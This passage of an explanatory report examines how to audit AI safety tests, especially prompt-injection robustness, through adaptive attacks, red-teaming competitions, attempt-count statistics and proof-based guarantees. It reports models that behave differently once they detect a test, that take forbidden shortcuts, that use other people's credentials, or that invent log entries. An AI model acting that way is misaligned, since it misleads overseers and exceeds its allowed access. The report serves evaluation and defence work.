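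Auditors depend on developers in other ways too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still remove sensitive or proprietary information, but could not remove findings just because it disliked them.

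Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors who share an office with a company's staff come to see them as friends, and that a right to redact undermines the audit from the start (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, but these would not stop auditors from becoming friends with the staff.

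The auditor's identity may affect a model's answers. In August 2026, the research group Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that they tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effect was small on average, but it could make a developer's own test and an outsider's re-run differ if the prompts or accounts reveal who is asking. An auditor can check for this by running some cases under both identities.

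### The re-runs that nobody publishes

All the cases above come from organisations that were able to finish a test and willing to publish it. The joint exercises relied heavily on open models, which auditors can test without anyone's permission. If a provider closes an auditor's account, or access ends before the second run, there is usually no result to publish, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the auditor from describing what happened. The published cases therefore can't show how often safety tests fail a re-run, or how often auditors are unable to attempt one.

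They can't show how common the known faults are either. Two other institutes happened to be running the same mathematics problems when Singapore got 89.9%, but for most published results nobody has a second score to compare.

It is also hard to tell what happens after an outsider finds a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, of which 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it, in which case an outsider would have to re-run the original test to find out.

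## What a pass shows about attacks nobody tried

Suppose a re-run of the 400-case test goes perfectly. The developer reported no successful attacks, the replay gives the same 400 verdicts, five runs with fresh keys find nothing new, a second judge agrees, and the transcripts show no faults. The auditor can now vouch for the developer's result. But a company thinking of buying the agent mostly wants to know whether an attacker could get through, which the audit hasn't shown.

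### From 400 cases to every possible input

Write y(x) for the verdict on an input x, with 1 for a successful attack, and C for the list of tested cases. What the auditor confirmed and what the buyer wants are then

pass: y(x) = 0 for every x in C, in the tested configuration

universal resistance: y(x) = 0 for every possible x, in every configuration that people use

C has 400 members, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens, and real inputs are often much longer. Failed attacks, however many, can't prove that a model resists every attack, although one successful attack disproves it.

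After 400 clean cases, the rule of three implies that the attack success rate among inputs from the same source is probably below 0.75%. That rate is an average over inputs, but attackers don't pick inputs at random and can search for the worst one. Suppose one input in a million from the tester's source gets past the model. A 400-case test will come back clean 99.96% of the time, and ordinary users will almost never run into the weakness, but an attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

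A perfect replay gives the same 400 verdicts whether or not some untried attack would work. Running with fresh keys only tests the same 400 attacks with the tools in another order.

Engineers can approve a bridge without driving every possible lorry over it because they know how untested loads relate to tested ones. If a bridge holds forty tonnes, it will also hold thirty. Nobody has a comparable general rule for language models, where small changes in wording can shift the behaviour a lot. Finding out how far a pass carries over to new attacks therefore takes experiments, and several teams have run them on systems that had done well in earlier tests.

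### New attacks on a model that had improved

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published such an experiment in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, in which an agent does office, travel and banking tasks in simulated environments. Some of the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting these attacks and much better than the version before it.

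According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI staff and attackers from UK AISI then developed new attacks for this particular model, using a random subset of the user tasks in one environment. On the tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had not designed them for those environments.

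An auditor who re-ran the original test would have got about 11% again, which was the correct success rate for attacks that existed before anyone had studied the model. Specialists reached 81% after studying it.

CAISI also tried simple repetition on five things an attacker might want the agent to do, from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing and deleting files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with 25 attempts each. About a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times, and in those cases an attacker would need a different attack.

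The average also mixed outcomes of very different severity. Theft of large amounts of data rarely succeeded but would do far more damage than the harmless email, so a system could meet a threshold for the average while failing in the most damaging cases.

### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations did something similar to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had tested with fixed lists of known attacks or automatic attacks not tailored to the defence.

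An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack after seeing the system's defenses. Nasr and colleagues used automatic methods that learn from each failed attempt and ran an online competition with more than 500 people.

| How the defence works | Number of defences | Attack success rate of the automatic adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Further training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
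| A separate filter that screens text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, and the attackers got past the other every time |

Two of the prompt defences had held the attack success rate to as little as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. One of them works like the reminder in Agent Security Bench, which lowered the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B by 4.8 points. The models and attacks were different, so the percentages aren't comparable. Both results can be true, because a defence can have a small, repeatable effect on a benchmark's fixed attacks and give almost no protection against someone who works around it.

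Secrecy helped one of the defences a little. Attackers who did not know how its hidden check worked succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew fully how it worked. A developer can therefore get a better test result by keeping a safeguard secret, but the advantage will last only until somebody works out the method.

Even an adaptive test can be too weak. The automatic search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants together broke all of them. An auditor using only the automatic attacker would have recorded the defense as holding in nearly a third of those scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust". In their view, an evaluator can at most try as hard as possible to break the defense and fail.

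These figures overstate what an ordinary criminal could do. The researchers assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and picked the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. For the filters, they also gave the attacker the filter's confidence score. They studied whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it takes. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, and a pass on a fixed list is reasonable evidence that a filter can do this.

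### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan opened to anyone. In it, 464 people attacked 13 leading models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000 in prizes. An attack normally counted only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it.

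Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A random sample of 400 attempts on Opus 4.5 would contain no successful attack about 13% of the time, even though the participants found many.

The number of successful attacks rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. If the models had only a few weaknesses, the line should have flattened as participants used them up. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack but not small variations, so part of the growth may come from people reusing one good idea. Still, nothing suggested that any model would have passed in a longer competition.

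The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's answer, and then decide whether to submit the attempt to the judges. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

A list of attacks that once beat a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one. In an extreme example from the competition, the organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models. A test made from these attacks would give every closed model in the competition a clean pass, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers chose the attacks for that property, but any list collected on one model may have the same problem to a lesser degree. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked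 on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less likely.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but they had only one turn to do it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen or succeed in real life.

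### Success by number of attempts

Some developers now use their *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model, to report how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

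| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, same test as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
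| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test as Opus 4.8 | – | 20.0% within 15 |

Only the last three rows are directly comparable. An attacker with 15 attempts is ten times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 as an attacker with one, so a buyer who saw only the single-attempt figure would wrongly think that attacks almost never work. Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 in both columns.

A reader can't calculate the second column from the first, because some attacks keep failing, as in CAISI's experiment. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured figure is 63%. The figures for Opus 5 don't show what happens after the fifteenth attempt.

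Irarrázaval (2026), a software developer, reports a much more reassuring result in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. He invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some quite sophisticated, and the secret never leaked. He says he now worries less about prompt injection.

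The rule of three would put the success rate of such emails below about 0.05%. But 78.6% of the attacks on the graphical interface of the same model, Opus 4.6, succeeded within 200 attempts. The participants had little feedback to learn from, because Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply to emails, since replies cost too much. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval also processed emails in batches at first, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made the assistant more suspicious of the rest, so he changed the setup to have it read each email separately. An attacker who sends a single email to an assistant that isn't expecting attacks may be more likely to succeed.

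### The tested system and the one people use

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding but not on a graphical interface, so a pass in one setting may not carry over to another, even for the same model. Safeguards are the most obvious difference between setups, and evaluators often switch them off to see what the model does without help. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive automatic attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

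A test without safeguards makes the developer's own product look weaker than it is. A test with safeguards may make another company's product built on the same model look stronger than it is, because that company may not get the same protection. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt.

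The result of Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 depended on Auto Mode, a setting that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but only with Auto Mode on. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%, higher than the 0.93% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

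The developer may also have tested a different *checkpoint* (a saved state of the model's weights) from the one it released, since training can continue after a safety test. This can matter, as the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same name but resisted known attacks very differently.

New tools give an agent new ways to do harm. When CAISI gave its agent access to a command line, it could often get the agent to run a program from an untrusted source. AgentDojo's original cases could not have revealed this because they had no such program to run. Longer conversations can also lead to harm that short tests miss. In a research paper published in November 2026, Anthropic argued that tests with a single prompt may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. For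 example, a model might refuse a request made in a single prompt but grant it after a long conversation.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers can copy the real product's safeguards, checkpoint and tools, but it is harder to keep the model from noticing that it is being tested. Made-up data, inconsistent tool replies and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction can all reveal the test. If the model behaves differently when it notices, these cues are also part of the test configuration. A replay reproduces them exactly, so it also reproduces any result that depends on them.

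OpenAI measured the effect by comparing how six models behaved in a safety test about respecting warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of its coding tool, Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the results. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

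The likely reason is that the models often guessed wrong about the test's purpose. When a model correctly concluded that it should respect the warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, possibly because it treated the warnings as an attack. OpenAI's researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. If the comparison holds, the test made these models look less safe than they were.

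An experiment with a newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice stresses that it is very tentative. It does suggest that when a developer runs an identical test on successive versions, part of the improvement could come from the newer model responding more to signs that it is being tested.

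Reading a model's reasoning catches only part of its awareness that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. An auditor who counted such disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling when it was probably rising. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models can distinguish a test from real use and whether they tend to do so. It uses simulated work inside an AI laboratory, mainly to test whether the model would sabotage safety research.

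More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* put an unreleased model into simulated versions of real use and estimated how often it would misbehave after release. The model suspected a test about as often as models do in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. For 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, the simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate than the old model's rate was. It was also more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 comparisons. These are small numbers, and a model can still notice the simulation if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. The method also predicts how a model behaves with ordinary users, whose requests resemble past ones, while an attacker can send requests that no earlier user sent.

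### Guarantees that cover untried inputs

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover attacks nobody has tried. Cryptographers define security against every attacker within stated limits, such as a limit on computing power, rather than against a list of known attacks. For language models, there is a simple proof of this kind for a method called *erase-and-check*.

Suppose a filter labels texts as harmful or harmless, and an attacker tries to confuse it by adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The system runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed 20. The system refuses if the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful.

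If the attacker added k tokens, where k is at most 20, one of the 21 versions has exactly those k tokens removed, leaving the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the system refuses, whatever the added tokens were. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this guarantee uses 21 checks to cover 10^100 possible endings of 20 tokens, without anyone having to try them.

The proof still covers only a narrow class of inputs, which excludes attacks that add 21 tokens, put the extra words somewhere else or translate the request into Zulu. It also requires the filter to catch the plain request. If the filter misses 8 of 100 plain requests, the guarantee covers only the other 92, and the developer has to estimate from a sample how often the filter catches requests outside those 100. The filter must also give the same verdict each time it reads the same text. On a server where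 rounding varies, a borderline verdict could change between the developer's check of the plain request and the filter's check of the same text inside an attack.

The number of checks grows quickly as the class widens. To cover three added tokens anywhere in a text of 100 tokens, the system would have to check 166,751 versions. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on the 21 versions of a text were independent, the system would refuse 19% of harmless requests. The real rate would be lower because the versions are so similar, but it can't be lower than the filter's own 1%.

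Developers can get a different guarantee by limiting what the system can do. No message can make an agent delete files if it has no means of deleting them. This guarantee covers every possible input but only one kind of harm, and it holds only if none of the agent's other tools can delete files, as a command line usually can.

### What fixed tests do well

A fixed test is a good way to check whether a new version of a system has become worse at something it used to do. Repeating exactly the same cases lets you compare the versions, and new attacks would confuse that comparison. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests under known risks, and Infobae says they are used to compare models and spot regressions. For other problems, OpenAI monitors its models during training and use, and gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. Those auditors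 found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task and had invented log entries.

Fixed tests can also improve behaviour on inputs they don't include if the cases come from real use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after several incidents, and turned the failures into test cases. It found that progress on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that a pass gives no information about other inputs. However, the evidence comes from the developer and concerns a model that went wrong without anyone attacking it. Ordinary users tend to produce situations similar to earlier ones, while an attacker has a reason to avoid them.

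Comparing models can be informative for attacks as well. In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often per attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. Both models eventually fail, but a buyer has good reason to prefer the one that takes attackers longer to break. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI under human control, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about untested settings. He also said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. That conclusion is much safer than one about every possible input, because it describes a general tendency and draws on many tests in different settings.

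### The same result in two wordings

Schneier on Security's headline that Claude Opus 5 "is better at resisting" prompt injection is a comparison, and the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts supports it. The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem in browsers is too strong, even with the "may", because no successful attacks in 129 independent scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% in similar ones. The main qualification, which the article includes, is that the zero holds only with Auto Mode on.

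A claim that the evidence supports names the version, the safeguards, the attacks, the number of attempts and the date, and also mentions what nobody tried. The auditor from the beginning of this section could report the perfect re-run in either of these ways:

**Overclaim:** An independent audit has confirmed that the agent is immune to prompt injection.

The tests support the claim that version 2.1 of the agent, with its filter on, resisted all 400 attacks on a fixed list on 3 September 2026, at one attempt per attack. An independent auditor replayed the run and got the same verdicts, and found no successful attack in five further runs with fresh keys. Nobody tested attacks designed for this agent, or the agent without its filter.
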